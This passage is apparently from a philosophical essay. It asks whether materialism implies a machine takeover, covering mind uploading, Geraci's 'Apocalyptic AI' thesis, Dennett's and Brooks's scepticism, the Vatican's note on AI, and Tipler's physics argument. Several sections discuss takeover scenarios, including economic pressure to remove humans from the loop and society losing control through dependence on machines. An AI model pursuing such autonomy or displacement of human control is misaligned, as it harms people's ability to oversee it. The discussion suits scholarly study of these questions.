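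3. The surgeon installs tiny relays that can switch the program in and the neurons out. The patient tries this with a button and should notice no difference.
4. The surgeon makes the switch permanent, removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump.
5. When no brain is left, the surgeon disconnects the old body and puts the computer into a new one.

Replacing the brain's 86 billion neurons in clumps of 100 would take a surgeon 860 million repetitions, or about 27 years at one clump per second. In *After Life*, Moravec's surgeon removes the brain a layer at a time.

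Moravec knew that some readers would say the patient dies on the table and a copy wakes up. He called their view "body identity", because it defines a person by the stuff of one particular body. He preferred "pattern identity", the view that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, whatever carries it. "If the process is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is mere jelly." Kurzweil holds much the same view. In *The Singularity Is Near* he compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The pattern can last for years even though the water is always changing.

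Moravec also suggested a method without surgery. A person would wear a small computer for most of their life, and it would learn to predict everything they did until it could fool their friends on the telephone. When the person died, the computer would take over in a robot body. This is his proposal closest to existing technology, since companies already sell chatbots trained on a dead person's messages. But it doesn't fit his own definition of a person, because the computer would copy behaviour. Block's imaginary lookup machine illustrates that two systems can behave alike while completely different processes go on inside them.

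### The charge of leftover dualism

John Searle, who invented the Chinese room, thought that researchers who hoped to create minds by programming were dualists without knowing it. Searle wrote that unless they accepted some form of dualism, their project "hasn't got a chance". His reasoning was roughly this:

1. A program is a purely formal thing, so many materials can run it, including silicon, water pipes and a man with a rule book.
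2. According to strong AI, running the right program is all it takes to have a mind.
3. The physical make-up of the brain therefore has no special connection with having a mind.
4. That separates the mind from the brain, which is what dualists do.

Searle thought this view kept Descartes's idea that the mental has no essential connection with the physical properties of the brain, though he granted that it did not include Descartes's belief in two kinds of substance.

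Functionalists can answer that a clock may use a pendulum or a quartz crystal, since keeping time is what makes it a clock, and this does not mean that clocks have a nonphysical part. They think that minds can likewise run on different materials but always need some material. Descartes thought that his mind could exist without any, so step 4 does not follow if "dualism" has its usual meaning. Searle also argued that a thinking machine would need causal powers equal to those of a brain, which a functionalist can accept. The dispute is about which of the brain's powers matter, and calling the functionalist answer dualism does not settle it.

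In *Letter from Hans Moravec*, Moravec (1999) called Searle's Chinese room "hoary" and said that it exposed a gap between traditional philosophical intuitions and the new sciences of mind. In 1986, though, he had conceded that pattern identity has "clear dualistic implications", because a mind that can move between machines has an identity apart from any of them. He then wondered whether a mind needs a machine at all. If a book contained a complete description of a person, the description would already determine how that person would respond to any event, so perhaps the person's future experiences would exist even if nobody ran it as a program. Moravec said he was not prepared to take this idea further.

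Searle's charge is fair at this point, since a mind that exists as pure mathematics needs no matter, and hardly any materialist would accept that. But functionalists don't have to go as far as Moravec. He had defined a person as a pattern and a process, and no process goes on in a closed book, even one that records the pattern.

In *How We Became Posthuman*, the literary scholar Katherine Hayles (1999) makes a historical version of the complaint. She describes "how information lost its body", meaning how people came to think of information as separate from the material that carries it. One step was the engineer Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which measured the information in a message by how improbable the message was, regardless of its meaning or medium. This simplification was sensible for designing telephone systems, but Hayles objects to Moravec applying it to people,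 as if a mind could move between containers without changing.

Functionalists agree with Hayles that information always has some physical form, but they disagree with her about how much the particular form matters. A person's moods depend partly on hormones from glands, and Moravec's patient wakes up in a robot body that presumably has none. Engineers might simulate the hormones, but they would also have to find out what else a mind gets from its body.

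### The duplicate case

Pattern identity is even harder to defend when one person becomes two. Moravec considered a matter transmitter, which scans a traveller, takes the body apart and sends a description to a receiver, which builds the same body from new atoms. If two receivers pick up the signal, two people step out, and Moravec thought both would be the original traveller. He compared the traveller to the message "I am not jelly", which is still one message however many copies of a book contain it.

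Suppose Ann enters the transmitter and one woman steps out in Paris and another in Rome. If both women are Ann, they must be the same person. But when one stubs her toe, the other feels nothing. Moravec answered that the copies start as one person and become two as their experiences diverge. In his view, destroying one copy the instant it arrived would kill nobody, but destroying one after a year would be murder. He admitted that he could not say how much their experiences must diverge before they are two people.

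This seems to leave out what the woman in Rome would lose. If somebody kills her a second after she arrives, the world loses almost no memories or skills, but she loses the rest of her life. Moravec called such fears an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when each person had only one copy. He may be right, but he has to show that the fear is a mistake. He argues that it is most useful to count the copies of a message as one message. That works for messages, but people, unlike messages, can be hurt and can look forward to things.

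Kurzweil was less sure than Moravec that a duplicate of a person would be the same person. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he imagines somebody copying him in his sleep and telling him in the morning that his old body is no longer needed. He would object, so he concluded that the copy would not be him. Yet he believed that he would survive if engineers replaced his brain bit by bit, and he regarded this as a puzzle because the result could be identical to the copy.

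### Chalmers and Pigliucci on uploading

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original.

To answer the question about consciousness, Chalmers imagines engineers gradually replacing a brain with artificial parts that do exactly the same jobs. The patient's consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade or continue throughout. If it vanished suddenly, replacing one tiny part, perhaps a single neuron, would end a rich inner life. If it faded, the patient might at some stage see only in black and white but sincerely insist that colours looked as bright as ever, because by assumption the new parts don't change the patient's behaviour. Chalmers finds both outcomes much harder to believe than consciousness continuing.

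The argument against fading is not conclusive. Some people blinded by brain damage insist that they can still see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. These patients reveal their blindness by walking into furniture, whereas Chalmers's patient would behave normally. But a critic who thinks consciousness depends on living cells would expect this normal behavior, since the new parts would produce the same words and movements with or without experience.

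The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, one such critic, answered Chalmers in the same book. He thinks consciousness is probably a biological process, more like photosynthesis than like calculation. A computer can simulate every step of photosynthesis without making any sugar, and he expects that a simulated brain would likewise produce no consciousness. Chalmers agrees that simulations often lack the properties of the real thing, as a simulated rainstorm is not wet. But a simulated computer is a computer, because being a computer depends only on how a system's parts affect one another. The photosynthesis comparison assumes that consciousness is like wetness in this respect, which is the point in dispute. Chalmers at least has an argument for his side, the case of gradual replacement, though it is not a proof.

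A conscious upload might still be a different person from the original. Chalmers imagines a twin who is identical to him, molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same pattern and the same kinds of experience, but if somebody killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. So a functionalist theory of consciousness does not imply pattern identity, and a materialist can believe that uploads would have minds but refuse to be uploaded because they might not survive.

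Chalmers gives an argument for each side. In the pessimistic one, he supposes that a machine copies the brain of a man called Dave without harming him. He calls the original man BioDave and the upload DigiDave.

1. In this case, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original brain survives, destroying that brain does not turn him into Dave.
3. So if the process destroys the brain, Dave does not survive as DigiDave.

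In the optimistic argument, engineers replace Dave's brain gradually:

1. They replace 1 percent of it each month for 100 months. No single replacement ends Dave's existence, so the finished upload is Dave.
2. Dave would also survive if they worked faster and took hours, minutes or seconds.
3. If a few seconds are enough, it is hard to see why replacing everything at once should be different.
4. So Dave survives instant uploading, even though it destroys his brain.

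The conclusions contradict each other, so at least one argument must fail. Some philosophers hold that a person survives as whoever continues them most closely. On their view, DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave no longer exists. But then DigiDave's identity depends on what happened to somebody else. Chalmers thinks Derek Parfit's work gives optimists a better answer. Parfit considered a person whose two brain hemispheres go into separate bodies. He thought the original person would be identical to neither of the resulting people but would have everything that matters in survival, twice over. Pessimists can answer the optimistic argument by saying that the intermediate stages are essential. If sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time, they still have the old ship, but if they build a duplicate from scratch, they have a new one.

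Chalmers leans towards the view that people can survive uploading. He is fairly confident about gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before letting anyone destroy his brain all at once. Philosophers are divided over the similar case of teleportation into new matter. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 percent thought the traveller dies. Those who define personal survival by psychological links such as memory favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while those who define it biologically favoured death by 70 percent to 12.

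Chalmers is a dualist about consciousness, but he is friendlier to uploading than Searle or Pigliucci, who both consider consciousness a natural product of biology. So dualism does not make someone enthusiastic about uploading, and such enthusiasm is poor evidence that a person holds hidden dualist beliefs.

### An explosion without uploading

Moravec's forecast of superintelligence did not depend on uploading. He called uploading his solution to the "annoying certainty" that machines would overtake people in every area, and he based that certainty on his estimates of computing power and his work on robots. In *After Life*, the robots have already caught up with people before anyone has the brain surgery that uploads them. Moravec offers the surgery to people who don't want to spend a long life listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He thought that in the very long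 run it would not matter whether the machines went on alone or took uploaded humans with them, because competition would make both the same.

If pattern identity is false, that would not prevent the machines from arriving. Emulated brains could help to build them, since DigiDave could design a better AI whether or not he was really Dave. But if everyone joined the merger that Kurzweil recommends and he was wrong about personal identity, the human era would end with the death of every human, and the machines that remembered being human would report that everything had gone well. The critics of uploading have therefore found a serious problem with the hope of living forever, but their arguments do little to make a takeover less likely.

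### Apocalyptic AI

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, gave the name "Apocalyptic AI" to the visions of Moravec, Kurzweil and a few similar writers. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares their books with ancient Jewish and Christian texts such as 4 Ezra, 1 Enoch, the letters of Paul and the Book of Revelation. These are the main parallels:

| | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
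|---|---|---|
| What is wrong with the present | Evil forces make good people suffer | Bodies learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will put it right | God, following a fixed plan | Evolution and accelerating technology |
| When | Soon | Within decades |
| The world to come | A new kingdom without evil | A universe full of thinking machines |
| Who will live there | People in glorified, angelic bodies | AIs and uploaded human minds |
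| The dead | God raises them | Advanced minds simulate them |

In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) write that Revelation and Moravec's story of the future both end in two stages. In Revelation, Jesus rules the Earth for a thousand years before it is finally destroyed. In Moravec's story, robots support humans in a comfortable retirement before machines replace biological life.

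Geraci also calls these writers dualists, but he mainly means that they value the mind and see the body as a burden. That is different from believing that the mind is nonphysical. Someone who thinks the mind is entirely a product of the brain can still resent that their brain forgets things and will die.

Some of the parallels prove little, because a campaign to eradicate malaria also starts with a bad present, identifies a remedy and promises a better world soon. The promises of new bodies and of resurrection are much more specific, so they seem less likely to match by chance.

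The predictions also differ from religious ones. Krüger (2021), in *"The Singularity is near!"*, points out that Revelation describes the New Jerusalem in great detail, while Kurzweil and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge say that nobody can see what lies beyond the singularity. In Jewish and Christian tradition, God judges people by their conduct, but the singularity would make everyone alive immortal, whatever they had done. Unitarian Universalists, however, believe that God will save everyone, and Kurzweil grew up as a Unitarian. Krüger warns against giving his upbringing too much weight, because other writers on the singularity promise the same thing.

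Krüger mentions a parallel that the philosopher Diane Proudfoot found between Kurzweil and Anselm of Canterbury. Kurzweil writes that the singularity, like the sun, is hard to look at directly, and Anselm said much the same in the eleventh century about the light in which God dwells. The likeness is striking, but Kurzweil could have thought of the comparison independently.

The physicist Frank Tipler explicitly connected his predictions to religion. He expected life to spread through the universe and process an infinite amount of information as everything collapsed into a final point, which he identified with God. He thought that the dead would live again there as computer simulations. DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology?*, attributes a "techno-theology" to Tipler, Moravec and Kurzweil, in which people place their ultimate hopes in technology. DeLashmutt, a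 theologian, objects that this gives machines a role that belongs to God. Readers who do not share his faith can reject this objection and still find "techno-theology" an accurate description.

### How the ideas could have travelled

Two stories can be alike without one coming from the other, so the religious explanation also needs a historical link between ancient prophecy and modern robotics. Krüger traces one through the Enlightenment, when philosophers replaced the Christian history of salvation with a law of progress that would carry all of humanity to happiness. Many of them also expected progress to accelerate. In the eighteenth century the historian Edward Gibbon described it as very slow at first and then increasing "with redoubled velocity", much as Kurzweil would two hundred years later. Krüger cites the scholar Ernst Benz, who thought this sense of acceleration came from Christians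 who believed the end was near, among them Christopher Columbus. The other main influence Krüger identifies is the American idea of the frontier, which Vannevar Bush, President Roosevelt's science adviser, extended to research in his 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. On this account, Kurzweil could have absorbed the pattern from secular American culture without reading the Book of Revelation.

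Geraci tests the influence of religion by looking at Japan. Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, finds sacred power in trees, rocks and things people have made. When Japanese factories began to install robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. Geraci argues that these traditions helped the Japanese welcome robots into public life, without the Western promise of escape from the body. This is consistent with the idea that religion shapes how people imagine machines. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, and Geraci says the subject needs considerably more data.

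Most of Geraci's evidence is about how Moravec's and Kurzweil's ideas later spread from their books to the public. Novelists such as Charles Stross and Cory Doctorow made uploading familiar. In 2007 a US congressional committee report discussed the singularity and cited Kurzweil. The next year *IEEE Spectrum*, a magazine that goes to more than 385,000 engineers and other professionals, published a special report on it. Kurzweil then co-founded Singularity University, with money from Google and others, and more than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on its first graduate programme. Geraci also surveyed robot enthusiasts and found that 30 percent had read at least one of Moravec's or Kurzweil's books.

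This shows that many people came across the ideas, but not that they believed them. Most contributors to the *Spectrum* report thought the singularity was a long way off or impossible. When Geraci visited the robotics institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people there told him they had never discussed these claims. The spread of the books also doesn't show what attracted their readers. One person might pick up *The Singularity Is Near* for its promise of eternal life and another for its charts of computer prices.

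### Belief in the singularity as faith

In *The Myth Of AI*, published fourteen years after his manifesto, Lanier (2014) also gives a religious explanation for the predictions. He says that many technical people reject traditional religion, look for something more scientific and then re-create the old superstitions. He says they expect a threshold that resembles the end of days, followed by a supremely powerful being that everyone should regard with "terrified awe".

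This does not contradict what he wrote in 2000. Someone who gives up God because of materialism may still fear death and want history to have a purpose, and may turn to computers to meet both needs. Materialism would then help cause belief in a singularity without giving any reason to think the belief true. The suggestion is plausible, although most materialists evidently do not believe in a singularity.

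Lanier worried mainly about the harm the myth does. Translation programs learned from the work of millions of human translators, and had to keep learning from it as languages changed, but nobody paid the translators because companies presented the program as a mind that worked by itself. Lanier compared this to telling people to build pyramids for a god when an elite really benefits. His complaint applies at least as well to the language models of 2026, which learn from the writing of almost everyone. But he also called AI "a fake thing", which is no longer believable of systems that prove theorems nobody had been able to prove. The exploitation he described could happen even if superintelligence were real.

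In 2012, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argued more precisely that belief in the singularity rests on faith. They compared it with belief in miracles, since both concern momentous events that are distant in time and that the believer has not seen. Such a belief can be reasonable if a good argument or enough observations support it. They found neither for the singularity and concluded that its believers were fideists, people who rest a belief on faith alone, but they did not conclude that the singularity would never happen. Krüger considers treatments like theirs too polemical and prefers to trace each religious and scientific element separately. The science writer Adam Becker renewed the criticism in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, which describes Silicon Valley's visions of AI and space as a promise of salvation through technology.

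The charge that these predictions rest on religious faith was stronger in 2012 than it is now, because believers can now point to measurements of progress at Anthropic and OpenAI. These measurements do not show that an intelligence explosion has begun, but people can argue about what they mean and change their minds when new ones appear, which is unusual in matters of faith.

According to Krüger, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote principles for believers in the singularity in 1999 that held out the prospect of a "true Utopia" with endless growth for every human being. He now expects superintelligence to kill everyone. If he had believed in the singularity only because it was comforting, he would have had no reason to start expecting it to be fatal.

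A defender of the religious explanation could answer that prophecies of the end have always contained terror as well as hope. Beth Singler, in an essay that Geraci and Robinson introduce, argues that anxiety is at the root of both. That may be true, but if the explanation fits people who expect heaven, people who expect extinction and people who have switched from one to the other, it would fit almost anyone with a strong opinion about AI.

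### When a belief's origin matters

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. In 1931 the Belgian physicist Georges Lemaître proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". He was also a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing the Book of Genesis into astronomy. In 1965 radio astronomers announced that they had found a faint glow left over from the hot early universe, which supported his theory regardless of his faith. Tipler's theory fared worse, because it needs the universe to collapse eventually, and in 1998 astronomers found that the universe's expansion is speeding up. Neither man's religion refuted his theory.

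Origins matter when people rely on a believer's word because they cannot check the argument for themselves. How much a prediction should move a listener depends on how much likelier the forecaster would be to make it if it were true:

odds after hearing the prediction = odds before × (chance of the prediction if it is true / chance of the prediction if it is false)

Suppose that a man who is terrified of death has a 60 percent chance of predicting immortality within his lifetime, whether or not it is coming. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so his prediction should not change anyone's mind. If a more careful forecaster would make the same prediction 60 percent of the time when it was true and 20 percent of the time when it was false, the ratio is 3, and hearing the prediction should triple the odds that it is true. So a religious or emotional origin can make a prediction useless as testimony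 without making it false.

In 1993 Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported on when her colleagues and other futurists expected people to be able to escape death by uploading their minds. According to Krüger, she found that nearly all of them, whatever their age, predicted it for about the time they turned 70. A technology cannot arrive at a different time for each forecaster, so these dates probably had more to do with the forecasters' hopes than with facts about brains or computers.

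Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 257 predictions about AI and found no sign that forecasters expected it to arrive just before their own deaths. They also found that many people predicted human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, whatever decade they were writing in, and that experts' dates were much like everyone else's. Outsiders therefore have little reason to trust a date just because an expert gave it, but habit seems to explain the predictions better than religious longing does.

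The best-known forecasters, Moravec and Kurzweil, don't fit Maes's pattern well either. Both were born in 1948. Moravec pushed his estimate later as he grew older and came to expect superhuman AI no earlier than 2050, when he would be over 100. Kurzweil would be 97 at his predicted date for the singularity, though at one time he took 150 vitamin pills a day in the hope of living to see it.

The religious explanation works best for the predictions with the least evidence. Nobody has data suggesting that future minds will want to bring back the dead, or could recover enough information to do so. The belief that the singularity is inevitable also needs an explanation, because it does not follow from materialism and Dennett's account of evolution counts against it. It closely resembles belief in divine providence and the Enlightenment's belief in a law of progress.

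The religious explanation is much less useful for Good's argument that machines might design better machines. Good had hopes of salvation, and in 1962 he imagined Russian and American superintelligences merging into a world government that would guarantee peace. But anyone can follow his argument without sharing those hopes, and the returns to AI research don't depend on the religious beliefs of the first person to predict an explosion.

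## Materialists who reject the prediction and non-materialists who accept it

If materialism leads to the prediction of a machine takeover, materialists who understand the argument should tend to accept the prediction, and people who reject materialism should have less reason to accept it. We can test this by looking at people who accept either materialism or the prediction but not both. Since anyone can hold inconsistent beliefs, the test is useful only if their reasons are sound.

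### Dennett's reply in 2000

Dennett replied to Lanier's challenge on Edge in 2000. McCarty (2000) quotes part of the reply in *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices*, a post to a mailing list for humanities scholars. In the quoted passage, Dennett considers whether Lanier meant that the totalists were hopelessly wrong because their dream was impossible, or that they were dangerous because they might succeed. Dennett thought the best reading combined the two, that the totalists could not build what they dreamed of, but that anyone who took them seriously would end up building something else that was evil.

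Dennett also compared Lanier to Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA and later turned against much of AI. Dennett thought that Weizenbaum had made important criticisms, but that his admirers understood almost nothing about the technology and heard only "a Voice on Our Side against the Godless Machines". He warned Lanier that such people would love his message but were not his friends.

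None of this answers Lanier's question. Dennett comes closer when he dismisses the idea that cell repair will soon make people immortal. Du Pasquier reports that he thought such hopes badly underestimate how complicated life is. Dennett believed that cells are machines, but he did not conclude that engineers would soon be able to repair them.

### Why Dennett did not expect conscious machines

Dennett later gave a fuller answer in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), where he wrote that the singularity has the marks of an urban legend because it combines a little scientific plausibility with a punch line that makes people shudder. In a 2019 discussion of superintelligence with David Chalmers, published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), he repeated his view that machines could be conscious because people are, calling people "robots made of robots made of robots"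 with no secret ingredient. But he added that "we're not going to see it".

He compared conscious AI to a bridge across the Atlantic. Engineers could build one, but it would cost too much and serve no sensible purpose, so he did not expect one even in a thousand years. This is the flaw that Lanier had asked about. Dennett accepted that thinking machines could exist but denied that they therefore would. He gave four main reasons:

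1. The world already has plenty of conscious agents, and artificial ones would not be as good.
2. The work would be enormously difficult. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, had taken an unknown number of person-centuries to build. Dennett considered it less than one percent of an intelligent, conscious AI.
3. Machines would make poor colleagues. Their owners could back them up and restore them after any disaster, so they would not be vulnerable in the way that people are, and Dennett did not think they could take moral responsibility for a decision.
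4. Nobody has a good way to give them goals. Writing the goals in by hand would be much harder than people think. If engineers let the machines learn and evolve instead, people would not be in control of the result.

Dennett concluded that people should build "smart tools" and not "artificial colleagues". But only the second reason is about whether engineers could build such machines. The others are reasons not to want them, and people often build things despite good reasons not to.

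Chalmers made this objection that night. He called Dennett's picture beautiful but doubted it was realistic. He gave the example of navigation software, which only showed drivers a route until Tesla added a button that let the car follow it. Chalmers expected the same to happen with weapons, financial trading and science, because keeping a slow human in the loop would put the system's owner at a disadvantage. Dennett answered that if such pressures made autonomous AI inevitable, "then we're in for a very bad future indeed". Dennett's doubts about the forecast therefore depended partly on people showing restraint.

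They also depended on consciousness. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sent in a question asking whether a machine could have goals and be extremely competent without being conscious. Dennett agreed that very intelligent systems need not be conscious in any interesting way. This greatly weakens his first reason, since a company with no use for a conscious machine might still want an unconscious one that could run a factory. Chalmers thought goals and the power to achieve them would be "enough to get the party going".

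The second reason has held up least well. Engineers trained neural networks instead of spending centuries turning Watson into an agent, and Anthropic estimates that Claude now leads part of the company's AI research. This does not show that Claude is conscious, but it is well beyond what Dennett expected of a tool.

### Losing control to machines that don't understand

Dennett worried more that people would lose control by coming to depend on machines. In his 2015 essay he imagined a diagnostic program that is more reliable than any doctor. A doctor who overruled it would risk a malpractice suit, so doctors would reasonably follow it, and in time they would lose the skill to diagnose patients themselves. Dennett had seen people lose smaller skills this way, such as reading a map or working out a square root by hand. He feared that if people came to depend on such systems everywhere, society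 might not survive a failure, and he thought a collapse of the internet could cause a fatal panic within days.

Dennett also thought people would trust the machines too much. He described the real danger as "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". In the 1990s he worked on Cog, a humanoid robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) whose eyes followed visitors across the room. One of his teaching assistants shook its hand and screamed that it was alive, although the arm was clamped to a bench and not attached to the robot.

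This is a materialist's forecast of people losing control, and it doesn't require superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. It also means that Dennett was less relaxed about AI than his joke about urban legends suggests. In May 2023 he wrote in The Atlantic that AI systems posing as people could destroy human freedom. That month he and Chalmers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. Someone could sign it without expecting an intelligence explosion, but Dennett's signature suggests that he had come to take the danger more seriously before he died in April 2024.

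### Brooks on people as machines

Rodney Brooks, who led the Cog project and directed MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also replied to Lanier in 2000. Kurzweil, writing on Edge, quotes him as calling Lanier "a closet Searlean", meaning someone who secretly agrees with John Searle about programs and minds.

Brooks (2002), in *Flesh and Machines*, answered one of Lanier's arguments in more detail. Lanier had pointed out that a computer can pass the Turing test either because it has become more intelligent or because the person judging it has become less so. His example of the second was people who borrow money they don't need because credit-rating software rewards them for it. He concluded that there is no real difference between artificial intelligence and putting up with bad software. Brooks accepted that people may make themselves stupid for the sake of software, but replied that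 this does not show that intelligent machines are impossible. He is right, because a computer could still become intelligent even if others pass the test only because their judges have become less so.

Brooks also thought Lanier was afraid to give up humanity's last claim to be special. In his account, Galileo took away humanity's place at the centre of the universe, Darwin took away its separate creation, and machines now threaten its belief that only people can think. Lanier may have been afraid, but that isn't evidence against his view, just as a fear of death isn't evidence against Kurzweil's.

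Brooks's own argument that machines could have emotions goes roughly as follows:

1. A person is a machine, made of molecules that interact according to physics and chemistry.
2. People have emotions and are conscious.
3. So being a machine does not prevent something from having emotions or being conscious.
4. If engineers built an exact material copy of a person, it would have them too.
5. Engineers could then change the copy a little at a time, until they had something made of silicon and steel that still worked like a person and would have emotions.

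A materialist should accept the first four steps. Accepting the fifth also requires functionalism, because many small changes can add up to one that matters. Searle, for example, could agree that the first copy feels pain but deny that the last one does.

Brooks called himself a hard-core reductionist. In *Will man-made robots rise up and demand their rights?*, a 2000 article, he wrote that it "just remains to be seen" whether people are clever enough to build machines that want and feel. He expected several "species" of robot. Some would be appliances, like refrigerators, that people would deliberately keep free of ethical complications. People would feel more and more empathy for other robots, which might one day ask for rights.

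Brooks did not expect a sudden takeover. In *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 report on the singularity, he wrote that machines would get more intelligent generation by generation, and that the singularity would be "a period, not an event". In 2014 he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI anytime in the next few hundred years. In 2018 he predicted that nobody in his lifetime would build a robot that understood itself and other people as well as a six-year-old does.

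One of Brooks's reasons is in the title of his essay *Mistaking Performance for Competence*, in MIRI's collection. If someone can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee, we can safely assume they know roughly how far a frisbee flies and that people don't eat frisbees. Brooks warned in 2017 that a program might produce the same caption without knowing any of this. That was a good warning about the programs of the time, but the language models of 2026 can answer questions about frisbees, so a sceptic now needs harder examples. Brooks's view that people are machines did not commit him to any date, so he could have kept it even if his dates had been wrong.

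### Dawkins on life after DNA

Harvey Blume wrote in *The American Prospect* that Richard Dawkins's work was important to cybernetic totalism "whether or not Dawkins himself subscribes to the full package". Lanier found it hard to imagine Dawkins speculating about a robot takeover, but Dawkins had already done so in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). There he discussed the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that clay crystals were the first things to evolve by natural selection and that DNA later took over from them. Dawkins wondered whether electronic machines might take over from DNA in the same way, and whether an intelligent computer of the far future would work out that its kind had descended from carbon-based life.

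In a 2017 video for the website Big Think, he said that, as a philosophical naturalist, he believed nothing in the brain breaks the laws of physics and that technology could in principle reproduce all of it. He thought conscious robots were probably a long way off. He also suggested that machines might run the world better than people do, and that it might not be a bad thing if the memory of Shakespeare and Beethoven survived in silicon after humans had died out, though he then called this science fiction.

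Dawkins was more sympathetic to the sixth belief on Lanier's list than Lanier expected, but he treated the predicted outcome as possible and did not argue that it was inevitable. Neither he nor Dennett thought that a takeover followed from materialism.

### A dualist who takes superintelligence seriously

Chalmers, who has given the most careful defence of the singularity argument, rejects materialism about consciousness. Brooks describes him in *Flesh and Machines* as a "hard-nosed materialist", which is a mistake. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued against materialism roughly as follows:

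1. We can coherently imagine a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience at all.
2. If we can coherently imagine such a creature, it is possible in the broadest sense, even if the laws of our universe rule it out.
3. If it is possible, the physical facts alone do not settle whether someone is conscious.
4. But materialism implies that the physical facts settle everything, so materialism is false.

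Most materialists reject step 2. They point out that people can seem to imagine water that is not H₂O, although water could not be anything else. Dennett rejected step 1 as well, because he thought anyone who really imagined all of a person's physical workings would have imagined a conscious person.

Chalmers thinks basic laws of nature, in addition to the laws of physics, connect a system's organisation with experience, so he expects a brain emulation to be conscious. In the zombie argument, a zombie does and says everything its conscious twin does, so it would be just as good at designing computers. Chalmers can therefore be a dualist and still accept every premise of his argument for superintelligence.

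Dennett began the Brooklyn debate by saying that he disagreed with almost nothing Chalmers had said, although he would emphasize different points. Both thought superintelligence was possible but not coming soon. Chalmers said that it would not happen within twenty or fifty years, but that AI would probably transform everything within two hundred. At the end of the evening, he said that Dennett regards our thinking about consciousness as "one giant delusion", a view that Chalmers loves but does not accept. They had argued about the nature of the mind for more than twenty years, but that disagreement made little difference to their forecasts. They disagreed much more about whether companies and armies would be content to use AI only as a tool.

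### Religious transhumanists

Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. Most are not religious, but some combine this hope with an established faith. The Mormon Transhumanist Association, founded in 2006, holds that science and technology are among the means God has ordained for people to become more like God, and expects both to play a part in the resurrection. The Christian Transhumanist Association regards technology as part of humanity's work in renewing creation.

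Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon group, makes an argument that starts from a prediction about technology and ends with God. It is roughly this:

1. Assume that humanity will not die out before it becomes far more capable than it is now.
2. Its descendants would probably create many worlds like our own past, for instance by simulating them.
3. If there are many created worlds and few original ones, ours is probably a created one.
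4. So we should believe that beings far more capable than ourselves created our world.

Cannon also argues that such beings would probably be compassionate, since a civilisation with enormous destructive power would otherwise have destroyed itself. He acknowledges that step 1 is an act of trust. Step 2 is a guess about what very different beings would want. Still, his argument shows that someone can believe in superhuman intelligence and think it makes God more likely.

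The Mormon example is a less clear case of non-materialists accepting the forecast. Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, taught that "all spirit is matter", only finer than the kind we can see. Mormons believe in God and an afterlife, but their scripture rules out an immaterial soul. Other Christian transhumanists are a better example because they do believe in such a soul. Many of these believers, though, expect people to improve themselves gradually, with no sudden explosion of machine intelligence.

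Kurzweil also gives evolution a religious meaning. On Edge, he calls it a "spiritual" process because it moves towards greater intelligence, beauty and love, qualities that people have attributed to God in infinite form. He also says there that no particular story of the twenty-first century is inevitable and that only the accelerating pace is certain. This is a weaker claim than the one Lanier attributed to him when attacking him and other forecasters.

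### The Vatican on artificial intelligence

In January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a note on how artificial intelligence differs from human intelligence. *Antiqua et nova* rejects the functional account of intelligence that Chalmers uses. According to the note, AI researchers use "intelligence" to mean the ability to perform tasks, which is all the Turing test measures. It argues that human intelligence belongs to the whole person, who has a body, relationships and a capacity to seek truth and goodness. It concludes that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think.

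According to the note, Catholics, unlike Descartes, believe that spirit and matter form a single nature in a human being, so the soul could not move into another body or a machine. They therefore have a reason similar to Searle's and Seth's for rejecting uploading, although they also believe that the soul survives death.

The Vatican nevertheless takes the dangers seriously. The note repeats Pope Francis's call for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. It mentions researchers who fear that such technology could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity itself, and says that this danger "demands serious attention". It also warns that people may start to worship AI and become enslaved to what they have made.

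This is consistent, because a weapon can kill people without thinking in the Vatican's sense. The note does not predict an intelligence explosion, and it mentions superintelligence only as something that others hope for or fear. But a Catholic who accepts all of it could also accept Good's argument, reading "intelligence" in the functional sense throughout. The Church's teaching about the soul rules out a machine that is a person, but not one that designs better machines than people can.

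### Tipler's argument from physics

Almost everyone discussed so far stops short of saying that a singularity must happen. Frank Tipler does say so. In *Inevitable Existence and Inevitable Goodness of the Singularity* (2012), he claims that the known laws of physics imply it. Tipler is also a Christian, and he thinks that the soul is a program running on the brain. If he were right, Lanier's word "inevitably" would be justified after all. The reasoning, which he developed over many years, is roughly this:

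1. According to quantum mechanics, information is never destroyed.
2. A black hole slowly evaporates, and if it evaporated completely, the information inside it would be lost. So the universe must end before that happens, which means that it must collapse.
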